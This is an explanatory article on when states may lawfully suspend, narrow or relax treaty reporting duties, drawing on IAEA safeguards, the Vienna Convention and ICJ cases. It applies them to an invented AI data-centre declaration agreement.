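# Suspending or Narrowing Safeguard Reporting Duties: Treaty Law, Regulation and Proposals for AI

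## What does it mean to suspend or narrow a reporting duty?

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to another treaty party, an inspectorate or a regulator at set times or after set events. Nuclear and arms control agreements require states to declare facilities and materials to each other or to an international body. Domestic laws place reporting duties on companies, and lawmakers have recently begun extending them to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who must tell governments about risks and serious incidents. Overseers base most of their later work on these reports. A party that wants less oversight can therefore stop reporting, or report less, without leaving the agreement.

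Much of the experience with suspending or narrowing reporting duties comes from nuclear inspection. No known treaty obliges states to declare their most advanced AI work to one another, so the AI example here is invented. Suppose that a state called Norland has agreed with its neighbours to declare every data centre that draws more than 50 megawatts. Each quarter it sends a joint inspectorate a list of these sites, giving each one's location, power capacity and number of AI chips. The January list has twelve sites. The inspectorate can buy satellite images and may visit the sites.

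### Why oversight starts from declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks that peaceful nuclear material does not end up in weapons, starts with what each state declares, before inspectors go and look. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model text for its agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, sets out the order of steps.

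The state sets up its own system of accounts for nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, it sends the agency an initial report on all nuclear material the agreement covers, which the agency uses to build a single inventory for the country. The state then reports changes in the inventory each month and sends a new balance after each physical count. Inspectors check that the reports agree with the plant's records and that the material is where it should be.

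All this feeds one figure, which the agency calculates for each accounting area and calls material unaccounted for. Leaving aside corrections for differences between what a shipper and a receiver measured, it is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as counted

If a plant starts the period with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15, its books should show 105. If inspectors count only 104.6, the agency has to judge whether measurement error explains the missing 0.4 kilograms. Without reports of receipts and shipments, inspectors can still enter the plant and weigh the 104.6 kilograms, but they have no expected total to compare it with unless they can get the movements from the plant's own records.

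Norland's case is simpler but works the same way. If an inspector counts thirteen large data centres on satellite images and Norland's January list has only twelve, the inspector can ask the government to explain the difference. If Norland has sent no list, the thirteen buildings prove very little, since some may fall below the threshold and one may be a warehouse. The inspectorate then lacks both the information Norland owed it and a claim to check against its own findings.

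Inspectors can use a declaration as a standard only if someone could find it false. They could check a declaration of "twelve sites above 50 megawatts", but not one that "Norland develops AI responsibly". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how the goals of AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims before they consider how to check them.

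The weakness of relying on declarations is that a state that cheats will leave the cheating out of them. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme that the IAEA uncovered only in 1991. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify whether declarations are complete as well as correct. So the agency also looks for undeclared material and activities. Inspectors still need the declarations for that search, because they identify an undeclared building by checking it against the list of declared ones.

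### Withdrawal, suspension, narrowing and silent default

Norland could leave the agreement. Withdrawal ends a party's membership, usually after a notice period, and the duty to report ends with it. If the agreement requires a year's notice, Norland must still submit four quarterly lists. Its neighbours then stop receiving reports on its data centres, but they know the date in advance and have a year to respond.

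When Norland suspends a duty, it stays in the agreement but stops performing that duty for a time. In April, for example, it might write that it will send no more lists until a neighbour lifts its restrictions on chip exports. (Iran took a step of this kind when it suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors.) The letter does not release Norland from the duty, so unless treaty law excuses the suspension, Norland is in breach from the first missed list. But the letter does give the neighbours a stated reason to dispute and a condition they could choose to meet.

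Narrowing is harder to spot than suspension. Norland keeps reporting, but it covers fewer facilities, events or details, or reports later than before. For example, the April list might arrive on time with nine sites instead of twelve, because the ministry now measures each building separately and no single building on the three missing campuses draws 50 megawatts. Or the list might include all twelve sites but omit the column for chips. In either case, an official would notice the change only by comparing the April list with the January one. It is also hard to judge whether Norland is acting in good faith. Its lawyers may honestly read "data centre" to mean one building, and the drafters may never have settled the point.

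A party is in silent default when it fails to report without claiming any right to stop. For example, a ministry might miss its April deadline for sending a list and send no letter to explain. It may be hiding something, or the one official who compiled the list may have retired. The inspectorate is missing the same data as it would be in a suspension, but it has no argument to answer and must first ask what happened.

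A silent default is easier to notice for some reporting duties than for others. If Norland misses a quarterly list, other states can see that it is overdue. A duty to report accidents has no fixed due date, so a quarter in which Norland hid an accident looks the same as a quarter without one. Nuclear agreements contain both kinds of duty. The state must send regular accounts, and it must also send a special report without delay if it has reason to think that it has lost more material than an agreed limit. A later stocktaking may still expose a loss of nuclear material, but an AI incident may leave nothing to count. Silence about incidents is therefore a more serious problem for AI than silence about buildings.

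A state's conduct does not always fit one label. A government may stop reporting without notice and call it a suspension only after someone complains. A state that stops submitting its lists but still admits inspectors has suspended one duty, though a neighbour looking at the agreement as a whole could fairly call that narrowing. The terms are clearest when applied to each duty separately.

### The nuclear vocabulary

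Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements often look to the nuclear regime. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA verification tools individually to see which might apply to AI. The nuclear regime also has established terms for what a state can suspend or narrow.

The basic instrument is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty under which a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and accepts the agency's inspections and checks, known as safeguards. The agreement covers all material subject to it, whether or not the state has declared it (IAEA, 2022), so a state cannot shrink its legal obligation by leaving material off the list. Under the model text, the agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so a government that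 wants to withdraw from reporting has to withdraw from the NPT. That is far more conspicuous than leaving only the safeguards agreement would be, which may be one reason why suspension and narrowing look attractive.

Most of the practical detail is in the subsidiary arrangements, a second document in which the agency and the state settle how and when to carry out the agreement. Code 3.1 of that document sets when the state must give the agency the design of a new nuclear facility. The old version set the date at 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility. In 1992 the agency's board approved a modified version, under which the state must send early design information as soon as it decides to build or to authorise building, whichever comes first. Because a reactor takes years to build, a state that returned to the old date on its own decision would narrow its duty by delaying the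 report until most of the construction was done. The model text provides for the state and the agency to change the subsidiary arrangements by agreement.

An additional protocol is a further agreement, based on a model the agency adopted in 1997, that widens what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows these treaties, describes this as a shift from counting known material to building a full picture of a country's nuclear activities, with access to undeclared sites when questions come up. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2023, 181 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and 136 of them also had an additional protocol. In the other 45, inspectors had fewer means of their own to make up for a missing report, although the model comprehensive safeguards agreement allows a special inspection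 when the agency finds the state's information inadequate.

Reports of trouble go to the IAEA Board of Governors, which IAEA training slides describe as a policy-making organ with 35 members. Under the model agreement, the Board may act without proof that a state has diverted material, on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. A state that stops reporting therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of evidence against it. But the Board must take account of the assurance that earlier checks have given, and must let the state offer reassurance before acting.

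Continuity of knowledge, the last of these terms, means an unbroken record of what was where. Without it, an inspectorate cannot confirm later declarations. Cameras and seals maintain the record between visits. A tutorial by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that inspectors return regularly to collect the tapes and check the seals. Inspectors cannot reach some material for long periods. Whitlock, in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, describes Canadian-designed reactors that are refuelled while they run. Inspectors cannot examine the fuel until it arrives in the spent fuel storage pool, so monitors at the reactor core and counters along the route record each bundle as it moves. If a counter stops for a month, inspectors cannot go back and observe what passed it during that time.

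For Norland, this means a suspension does damage after it ends. Suppose it skips the April and July lists and sends an honest one in October. Inspectors can check the October list against what is in the buildings, but they cannot establish whether 10,000 chips left one site in May and came back in September. Norland's own records might fill the gap if it kept them (the nuclear model text provides for keeping records for at least five years), but those records come from the party under inspection, and the inspectorate has gathered little from the missing months to check them against.

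### Two levels of AI reporting

AI reporting happens, or could happen, at two levels, from developers to their governments and from governments to each other. Private companies build many of the most capable systems, so a government often learns of a failed test or an escaped program, and can report it to other governments, only if the company tells it.

Paul Triolo, who works on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA what the United States and China would need to do before using the channel for AI incidents that they agreed in September 2026 to set up. Both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The order matters in practice. If one country's companies must report every unauthorised intrusion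 by an AI agent and the other's must report only those that cause injury, a shared threshold for intrusions will lead only the first government to send notices, even if both act in good faith.

Nuclear reporting has the same two layers. A state's reports to the IAEA rest on records from individual plants, and the model agreement requires the state to organise that record-keeping, so the treaty affects plants through their governments. AI reporting has no such link. The nuclear regime binds states by treaty, while most AI reporting duties bind companies under domestic law, and a company can meet all of them without any other country learning anything.

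In the hypothetical case of Norland, the invented treaty links companies' reports to the ministry with the state's reports to other countries, so a failure can start at either level. If a company that owns five of the twelve sites stops sending figures to the ministry, the ministry has to list only the other seven or repeat the old figures without knowing whether they are still correct. From abroad this looks like narrowing by the state, although no minister decided on it. If Norland suspends its lists while its companies go on reporting at home, the information still exists, and the government can hand it over when the dispute ends. The neighbours would want to know which of the two has happened, but they cannot tell from a missing list alone.

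The difference in legal form also changes what the four words mean. A company cannot withdraw from a statute by giving notice; it would have to move its business out of the law's reach. A company that defaults answers to a regulator with power over it, while a state in default answers to other states. The IAEA inspects and evaluates but relies on the UN Security Council and individual governments for enforcement, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*. A state, unlike a company, can also change the law. If its legislature finds AI reporting inconvenient, it can relieve developers of the duty, and where no treaty requires the reports, other countries lose a source of information even though no one has broken a promise to them.

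## When does treaty law let a state suspend a duty on its own?

In its April letter, Norland refuses to send more lists until a neighbour lifts its restrictions on chip exports. That refusal is lawful only if some rule of international law permits it. Most of the relevant rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, change and end treaties. It took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. Under Article 42, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only on grounds that the treaty or the Convention provides, so a new government may not stop sending the lists just because it dislikes them.

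Many states have never joined the Convention, but much of it still binds them as customary law, unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, found that the Convention's articles on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances reflect customary law "in many respects". It applied them to a treaty that two states had made before either ratified the Convention.

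### Leaving and pausing by the treaty's own terms

The simplest ground is a clause in the treaty. Under Article 54 a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every party consents. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

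Suspension follows the same pattern. Under Article 57, the parties may suspend a treaty as its own terms provide, or by consent of all. Under Article 58, a smaller group may suspend it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this, the other parties keep their rights and carry no extra burden, and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The group must normally notify the other parties. Norland and one friendly neighbour could hardly use this rule to stop sending their lists. The lists go to a joint inspectorate that serves everyone, so the other neighbours would lose information that the agreement entitles them to.

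If the agreement has no clause on pausing and the neighbours will not consent, Norland needs one of the grounds that the Convention supplies.

### When another party breaks the treaty

Under Article 60, a material breach by one party can free the other parties from their duties. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's aims.

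Suppose one neighbour, Estmark, secretly runs a 400-megawatt data centre and leaves it off its lists. The agreement exists to show the parties where the largest data centres are, so hiding one of that size would probably count as a material breach, while sending a list a week late would not. Norland would have to prove the breach. A missing list is obvious, but Norland would need satellite images, power records or a witness to show that a list is false.

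If Norland and Estmark were the only two parties, Norland could suspend the agreement "in whole or in part". It could stop its own lists and go on admitting inspectors, for example. The rules are tighter when there are more than two parties, because a suspension may then hurt states that have done nothing wrong. Article 60 provides three routes:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend the treaty or end it, either towards Estmark alone or among everyone.
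- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty, but only between itself and Estmark.
- Any party may suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone, if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

Disarmament is the usual example of the third kind. A state that scrapped its missiles because all the others did is in danger as soon as one of them rearms. Whether Norland's agreement is of this kind depends on what the lists are for. If the parties only exchange information, Estmark's cheating leaves Norland's list as useful to its honest neighbours as before and changes Norland's own position little. If the lists serve to check a shared limit on computing power, each party holds back because it believes the others do too, and one hidden site can remove every party's reason for restraint. Norland would then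 have a fair case for stopping its lists altogether. Under a plain exchange of information, Norland would have to show that the hidden site specially affected it, and could then withhold its list only from Estmark.

The parties can also write their own rules on breach into the treaty, and Article 60 leaves any such rules intact.

### What the Danube dams case adds

Judges applied these grounds strictly in a dispute over dams. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power plants on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October. Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume, and in November 1991 it began building a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that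 it would end the treaty six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water for its own use before returning it to the main bed.

Hungary maintained that it had stopped only certain works and had never suspended the treaty itself. A state that stops reporting but stays in an agreement is in much the same position. Despite Hungary's argument, the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and then abandon the works. It also held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice of termination had not ended the treaty.

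Hungary relied mainly on Variant C as the breach that justified its notice. The Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, and that the construction before then was lawful. Hungary had therefore given notice five months before any breach. Norland would face the same problem if it saw Estmark building a huge data centre and immediately stopped providing its own lists. A half-finished hall draws far less than the agreement's 50 megawatts, so Estmark would not yet have failed to declare anything.

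Article 60 lets a state suspend or end a treaty only for a material breach of that treaty. The Court held that a violation of another treaty, or of general international law, may justify other measures but is not a ground for ending the treaty under the law of treaties. The April letter therefore fails as a claim under Article 60, because Norland's agreement contains no promise about chip exports.

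The Court also considered which state had breached first. Czechoslovakia's diversion was unlawful, but it resulted from Hungary's earlier breach, and the Court held that Hungary had by its own conduct "prejudiced its right to terminate the Treaty". If Norland sends a list with three sites missing and Estmark stops its lists in reply, Norland will struggle to use that as a reason to stop its own. The agreement also stays in force when both sides are at fault. The Court found that both states in the case had breached the treaty but that it was still in force, and told them to negotiate in good faith over how to achieve its aims. Each owed the other compensation unless they agreed otherwise.

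### Impossibility and changed circumstances

Two further grounds require no wrongdoing. Under Article 61, a party may end or leave a treaty that has become impossible to perform because an object essential to it has permanently disappeared. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. A party may not rely on an impossibility caused by its own breach. The International Court of Justice recalled that states at the conference that drafted the Convention considered extending the rule to a government that cannot make payments because of serious financial difficulties, but declined. They accepted that such difficulties might excuse a failure to perform, but not that they should justify suspending the treaty.

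Norland could use Article 61 if a fire destroyed the only system that records the power draw of its data centres, and only until it had built another. A shortage of staff would not be enough. (Iran has pleaded impossibility towards its nuclear inspectors.)

Article 62 lets a party leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties", and the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A party cannot rely on the article if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

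Hungary cited political upheaval, the falling profitability of the dams, better environmental knowledge and new environmental law. The Court rejected all of these grounds, even though communist rule had ended in both countries between the signing and the notice. It found that the politics of 1977 were not closely enough tied to the purpose of a treaty about energy, floods and navigation. It also found that the record did not show that profits were bound to fall far enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that allowed the parties to adapt to it. The Court added that the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

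For AI, the most discussed change is progress by a country outside the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Finke thinks Article 62 would probably become relevant if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

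That seems too generous to the state that wants to leave. Any government that negotiates such a cap will ask what happens if an outsider catches up, so it can hardly call that event unforeseen. Finke plans for this event when working out how much notice a withdrawal clause should require. The negotiators could record in the preamble that the agreement depends on outsiders staying well behind. This would help to prove that the outsiders' lag was an essential basis of consent, but it would also prove that the negotiators had foreseen the change. If they also provide for regular reviews, a court could cite those reviews, as the Court cited the adaptation articles in the Danube treaty. The negotiators would do better to include a withdrawal clause than to rely on Article 62.

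A reporting duty fits this ground for suspension even less well than a cap does. Suppose a country outside Norland's agreement is well behind in January but overtakes every party by June. A cap would then hold Norland back while the outsider pulled further ahead, so Norland could at least argue that the obligation had become a different one. If Norland's duty is to list twelve data centres, the list may have become more sensitive since January, but how much Norland has to do has barely changed.

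### A fear for national security

Norland's intelligence service might instead warn that an enemy could use the lists to choose targets for sabotage. The Vienna Convention has no general exception for national security, so Norland would have to find one in the agreement or invoke necessity.

Necessity is part of the law on when a state is responsible for a breach, and it applies when a grave and imminent danger threatens an essential interest. The International Court of Justice explained that necessity can only excuse a state for failing to carry out a treaty, not end the treaty. The treaty may lie dormant while the danger lasts, but the duty to comply resumes as soon as the danger has passed.

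Hungary had justified its stoppage by claiming a "state of ecological necessity". In 1989, a committee of its Academy of Sciences had reported that it did not know enough about the environmental risks and that nobody could be certain the harm would follow. Norland's warning has the same weakness because it concerns something an enemy might do. The risk also existed when Norland signed, since a list of locations always shows where things are. If the service had intercepted a plan to attack three named sites next week, Norland would have a much better case for leaving those three off the next list, but a poor case for withholding the other nine.

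Some treaties let a party withdraw when extraordinary events threaten it. Finke gives the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as examples, and several AI proposals also contain withdrawal clauses. But a right to withdraw does not allow a state to remain a party and stop reporting.

### One clause or the whole treaty

A state that suspends its reports usually wants to keep the rest of the treaty in force, including the reports that others send. The Convention makes this difficult. Under Article 44, a party with a right under the treaty to suspend it can only suspend the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. The same rule applies to most of the Convention's own grounds for suspension, including impossibility and changed circumstances.

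An exception applies where the ground concerns only particular clauses. Those clauses must be separable from the rest, they must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing with the remainder must not be unjust. Norland's reporting clause would probably fail the second condition, because the other parties agreed to open their own sites on the understanding that everyone would send lists. Article 60 is the main way around this, since it lets a victim of a material breach suspend a treaty "in part". Norland might therefore lawfully stop sending its lists while keeping the rest of the agreement in force if Estmark cheats. If it relied on changed circumstances, it would have to suspend the whole agreement and would lose its claim to its neighbours' lists as well.

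### Notice, waiting and resumption

Even a state with good grounds for suspending a duty must first notify the other parties under Article 65, stating the step it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may take the proposed step through a written instrument. If any party objects, the parties must seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they don't reach one within twelve months of the objection, any party to the dispute may start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General.

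If Norland's neighbours receive its notice on 1 April, it still owes the April list and could first withhold the July list. If Estmark objects in June, conciliation may not begin until the following June, after four more lists have fallen due. The notice period is less definite for states outside the Convention. The International Court of Justice treated these procedures as generally reflecting customary law, based on a duty of good faith, and held that the proper length of notice depends on the case. It did not need to set a minimum period in Hungary's case, where the six days' notice expired months before Czechoslovakia had done Hungary any injury.

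Under Article 65, a state that gave no notice, such as one whose ministry silently stopped sending its lists, may still raise its ground later, in answer to another party that demands performance or alleges a breach. But under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on another party's breach, or on changed circumstances, if it learns the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it accepts that. If Norland discovers Estmark's hidden site and goes on exchanging lists for three years without protest, it may no longer be able to rely on that breach.

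Under Article 72, the parties concerned owe each other no performance during a valid suspension, but their other legal relations under the treaty continue, and they must not do anything that tends to obstruct resumption. Norland should therefore not destroy its power records during a suspension, since the inspectorate would need them when the lists resume, though no court seems to have ruled on reports in particular.

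### Countermeasures

Norland may also be able to take a countermeasure, which leaves the treaty in force. A countermeasure is a temporary and normally unlawful failure to perform a duty, which a state uses to make another state end its own breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which cover the law of state responsibility. Under the articles, a wrongful act may be an "action or omission", so failing to send a required report can be one.

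In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice set out conditions for countermeasures that also appear in the Commission's final articles, although the Commission had only a first draft at the time. The other state must already have committed a wrongful act, and the countermeasure must be aimed at that state. The injured state must first have called on it to stop or make amends. The countermeasure's effects must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the rights at stake. The measure's purpose must be to bring the other state back into compliance, so it must be reversible.

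Czechoslovakia met the first two conditions, since Hungary had broken the treaty first and had ignored many requests to resume. It failed the proportionality condition because it had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Variant C was reversible.

A countermeasure and a suspension for breach can look identical from outside, as both produce a missing list. The law treats them differently.

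| | Suspension for breach under Article 60 | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong that permits it | A material breach of the same treaty | Any breach of international law that injures the state |
| Effect on the duty | The duty stops between the parties concerned | The duty remains, but the law excuses non-performance |
| First step | Notice, then normally a three-month wait | A demand that the other state stop or make amends |
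| Limit on scale | None in the article beyond its own conditions | Proportion to the injury |
| End | No date in the Convention | When the other state complies |

The April letter has its best chance of being lawful under the first row. If Estmark promised in a trade agreement not to restrict chip exports and is now restricting them, Norland may respond with countermeasures even though the data-centre agreement has nothing to do with chips. Without such a promise, Estmark's restrictions are unfriendly but lawful, so they don't justify countermeasures.

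Even if Estmark did break a promise, Norland must demand an end to the restrictions before it stops sending any lists. A letter that makes the demand and stops the lists on the same day does not meet this requirement. Norland must also direct the measure at Estmark, but one list goes to an inspectorate that works for all the neighbours. Withholding that list would break Norland's duty to several innocent states, and Estmark's conduct does not excuse this. If the agreement allows it, Norland could ask the inspectorate to keep the list from Estmark alone. The problem does not arise in a treaty with only two parties, which may be one reason why the United States could describe its withholding of data from Russia under New START, their nuclear arms treaty, as a countermeasure.

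Reversibility is harder to judge. Norland can keep its records and hand over the missed lists once Estmark relents, and in that sense withheld reports are easier to restore than a diverted river. But late lists cannot restore continuity of knowledge, and they become less useful as the gap grows. A countermeasure lasting one or two quarters is therefore easier to defend than one lasting years.

### Who decides whether the suspension is valid?

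Each of these grounds depends on facts that the other side will dispute. If a state could escape the treaty's dispute body by announcing that it had suspended the treaty, nobody would test its claim. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972), India argued that suspension had removed the dispute body's jurisdiction.

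In February 1971, after hijackers diverted an Indian aircraft to Pakistan, India stopped Pakistani civil aircraft from flying over its territory. Two aviation treaties of 1944 gave Pakistan overflight rights, and under both, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decides disagreements over "interpretation or application". Pakistan complained to the Council in March. India objected that the Council had no power to hear the case, because a dispute about suspending a treaty was not one about interpreting or applying it. India said the treaties had been out of operation between the two countries since their fighting in 1965, and that in any event Pakistan's material breach over the hijacking entitled India to suspend them.

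The Council decided that it could hear the case. India appealed to the International Court of Justice, which rejected the appeal by fourteen votes to two. The Court reasoned that one purpose of a dispute clause may be to test whether a suspension is valid, and that such clauses would become "potentially a dead letter" if a mere allegation could defeat them. The Council would also have to interpret the treaties to judge whether Pakistan had committed a material breach of them. The Court did not decide whether India had been right to stop the flights.

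Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates later brought a similar appeal in a dispute with Qatar, the second of its kind according to *The Middle East Air Blockade*, an article in *Air and Space Law*. They too argued that the Council would have to rule on matters outside its powers. SCC Online reported that the Court relied on the 1972 judgment and found that the dispute fell within the Council's jurisdiction.

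If Norland's agreement lets a council of the parties decide disagreements about its application, Norland cannot use its April letter to take away the council's power to decide them. This holds only if the agreement contains a dispute clause, and a government that expects to suspend its reports one day has a motive to leave that clause out.

A ruling may also come too late to matter. Pakistan waited more than seventeen months just to learn which body could hear its complaint. Hungary stopped work in May 1989, and the judgment came in September 1997. Norland would have owed 33 quarterly lists in that time. A dam remains in place during a long case, but an AI judgment delivered after eight years would concern data centres full of obsolete chips.

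### What happens to reporting duties in war

The Vienna Convention leaves open what happens to treaties when fighting breaks out. In *Effects of Armed Conflicts on BITs*, a paper on bilateral investment treaties, Ackermann (2016) writes that war no longer ends all treaties between the enemies, as it did under the traditional rule. Ackermann adds that customary law remains unclear because states have acted inconsistently and scholars disagree.

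The International Law Commission took up the effects of armed conflict on treaties in 2004 and finished eighteen articles in 2011, according to Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. The Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011) start from the principle that an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, whether the treaty is between the enemies or between one of them and a state at peace. The effect depends on the treaty's provisions, its subject and the kind of conflict. An annex lists kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue in wartime, beginning with those on the law of armed conflict.

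The articles are guidance and do not bind states as a treaty would. In the draft resolution *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, the UN General Assembly only "takes note" of them, commends them to governments and leaves open whether to adopt them later.

Norland could not invoke them over a quarrel about chips, because they apply only where there is resort to armed force. If Norland and Estmark were at war, Norland would have a serious argument for keeping the coordinates of its data centres from an enemy that might bomb them. Its argument for withholding the coordinates from neighbours outside the war would be much weaker, unless it could show that the inspectorate was likely to leak them.

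## How can a state lawfully report less by agreement?

A state can report less without pleading a breach, a disaster or a war if its agreement already provides for lighter reporting. Drafters often relax only some duties, for states with little to declare or states in an emergency. Some clauses require the inspectorate to agree, while others require only a notice. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a developing country decides for itself whether to report less.

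### States with very little nuclear material

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires monthly reports, which would be mostly empty for a country with no reactor and only a little uranium in a university laboratory. Since 1974 the IAEA has offered such countries a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the detailed procedures while the state stays below set limits. Both the state and the IAEA must sign the protocol, and the agency's Board of Governors approves the text.

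The limits come from the IAEA model agreement. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the limit is one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight, but the weight of uranium depends on its enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235:

- at 20 per cent or more, counted weight = actual weight × enrichment
- below 20 per cent, counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

A state could therefore hold 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1), but only about 1.1 kilograms at 90 per cent, a level suitable for weapons. Less sensitive material has separate limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty of thorium.

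The original protocol, which the IAEA annexed to its *Standard Text of an Agreement*, suspended all but five articles of the agreement's procedural part. The state still had to report imports and exports once a year. It also had to notify the agency before its holdings passed the limits, or six months before it put nuclear material into a facility, whichever came first. But it did not have to submit an initial report on what it held, and inspectors had no right to check on site.

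The protocol therefore left a gap in oversight. A state qualified by having little material, but the agency could not verify that it did. The state could also build an entire reactor while the protocol was in force, since the full duties returned only when fuel was about to arrive. According to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, the agency first noted the flaws in its safeguards report for 2003. In 2005 the Board found that the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too much.

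The Board kept the protocol but changed its terms, which the IAEA published in *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). A state now loses the protocol as soon as it decides to build or authorise a nuclear facility, and must tell the agency of that decision at once. States under the protocol must also send an initial report on their nuclear material, and inspectors may visit to check it. The new text keeps thirty articles of the procedures in force instead of five. Monthly accounting reports and routine inspections remain suspended, so a small state still has much less to do than one with a power reactor.

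The Board could stop approving protocols on the old terms, but changing those already in force required each state's agreement in an exchange of letters with the agency. According to IAEA figures, 76 protocols were in force when the Board acted. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA counted 86 states on the revised text and 13 still on the original as of 30 June 2025, twenty years after the Board acted. In the preceding twelve months, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended their protocols, and Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol.

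States that keep the original protocol are not breaking their agreements, but the IAEA now withholds its yearly finding on whether their nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached a finding for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. The agency withholds the finding because it lacks the information to judge, and this is not an accusation against these states. In June 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) again urged the remaining states to update or rescind their protocols.

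### Relief for particular material

States with reactors and fuel plants cannot use the protocol, but they can seek relief for particular batches of material. The IAEA model agreement provides several ways to do this, and the agency's role differs in each.

| Material or planned use | What the agency does | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gram amounts in instrument sensors, or holdings within the one-kilogram and tonne limits | Exempts the material if the state asks | Safeguards return if the state processes or stores it with safeguarded material |
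| Material that is used up, too diluted for nuclear use or practically irrecoverable | Determines that this is so, which ends safeguards | There is nothing useful left to check |
| Exports | Ends safeguards in the exporting state once the recipient takes responsibility | The agency keeps a record of the transfer |
| Non-nuclear products such as alloys or ceramics | Agrees with the state on when safeguards may end | If the material is recoverable, the state may seek an exemption instead |
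| Military uses other than weapons | Agrees on timing, procedures and reports | Safeguards return when the material goes back to peaceful use |

The agency must grant an exemption that meets the conditions, because the text uses the word "shall". The limit protects oversight. It applies to all the exempted material in the country at any one time, so a state with ten laboratories cannot exempt a kilogram in each.

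Termination needs a firmer check because it is usually final. If a plant operator could write off three kilograms of plutonium as lost in the pipes, a government could take the material and report it as waste. The model agreement therefore leaves the decision to terminate to the agency. If a state thinks recovering material from residues is not practicable for now, it must consult the agency on suitable safeguards, and the material stays subject to them.

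### Submarine fuel

The last row of the table covers an activity the agency cannot watch at all. The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from making them, but it allows some other military uses of nuclear material. The usual example is a submarine reactor. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use, in three steps.

First, the state tells the agency about the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised elsewhere to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from the material while it is outside safeguards. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports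 of it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency must consent to the arrangement, but its consent covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Suppose a navy declares that it has loaded 400 kilograms of enriched uranium into a submarine for twenty years. The agency cannot check this until the fuel is removed, so if some of it was never loaded, inspectors might not find out for two decades.

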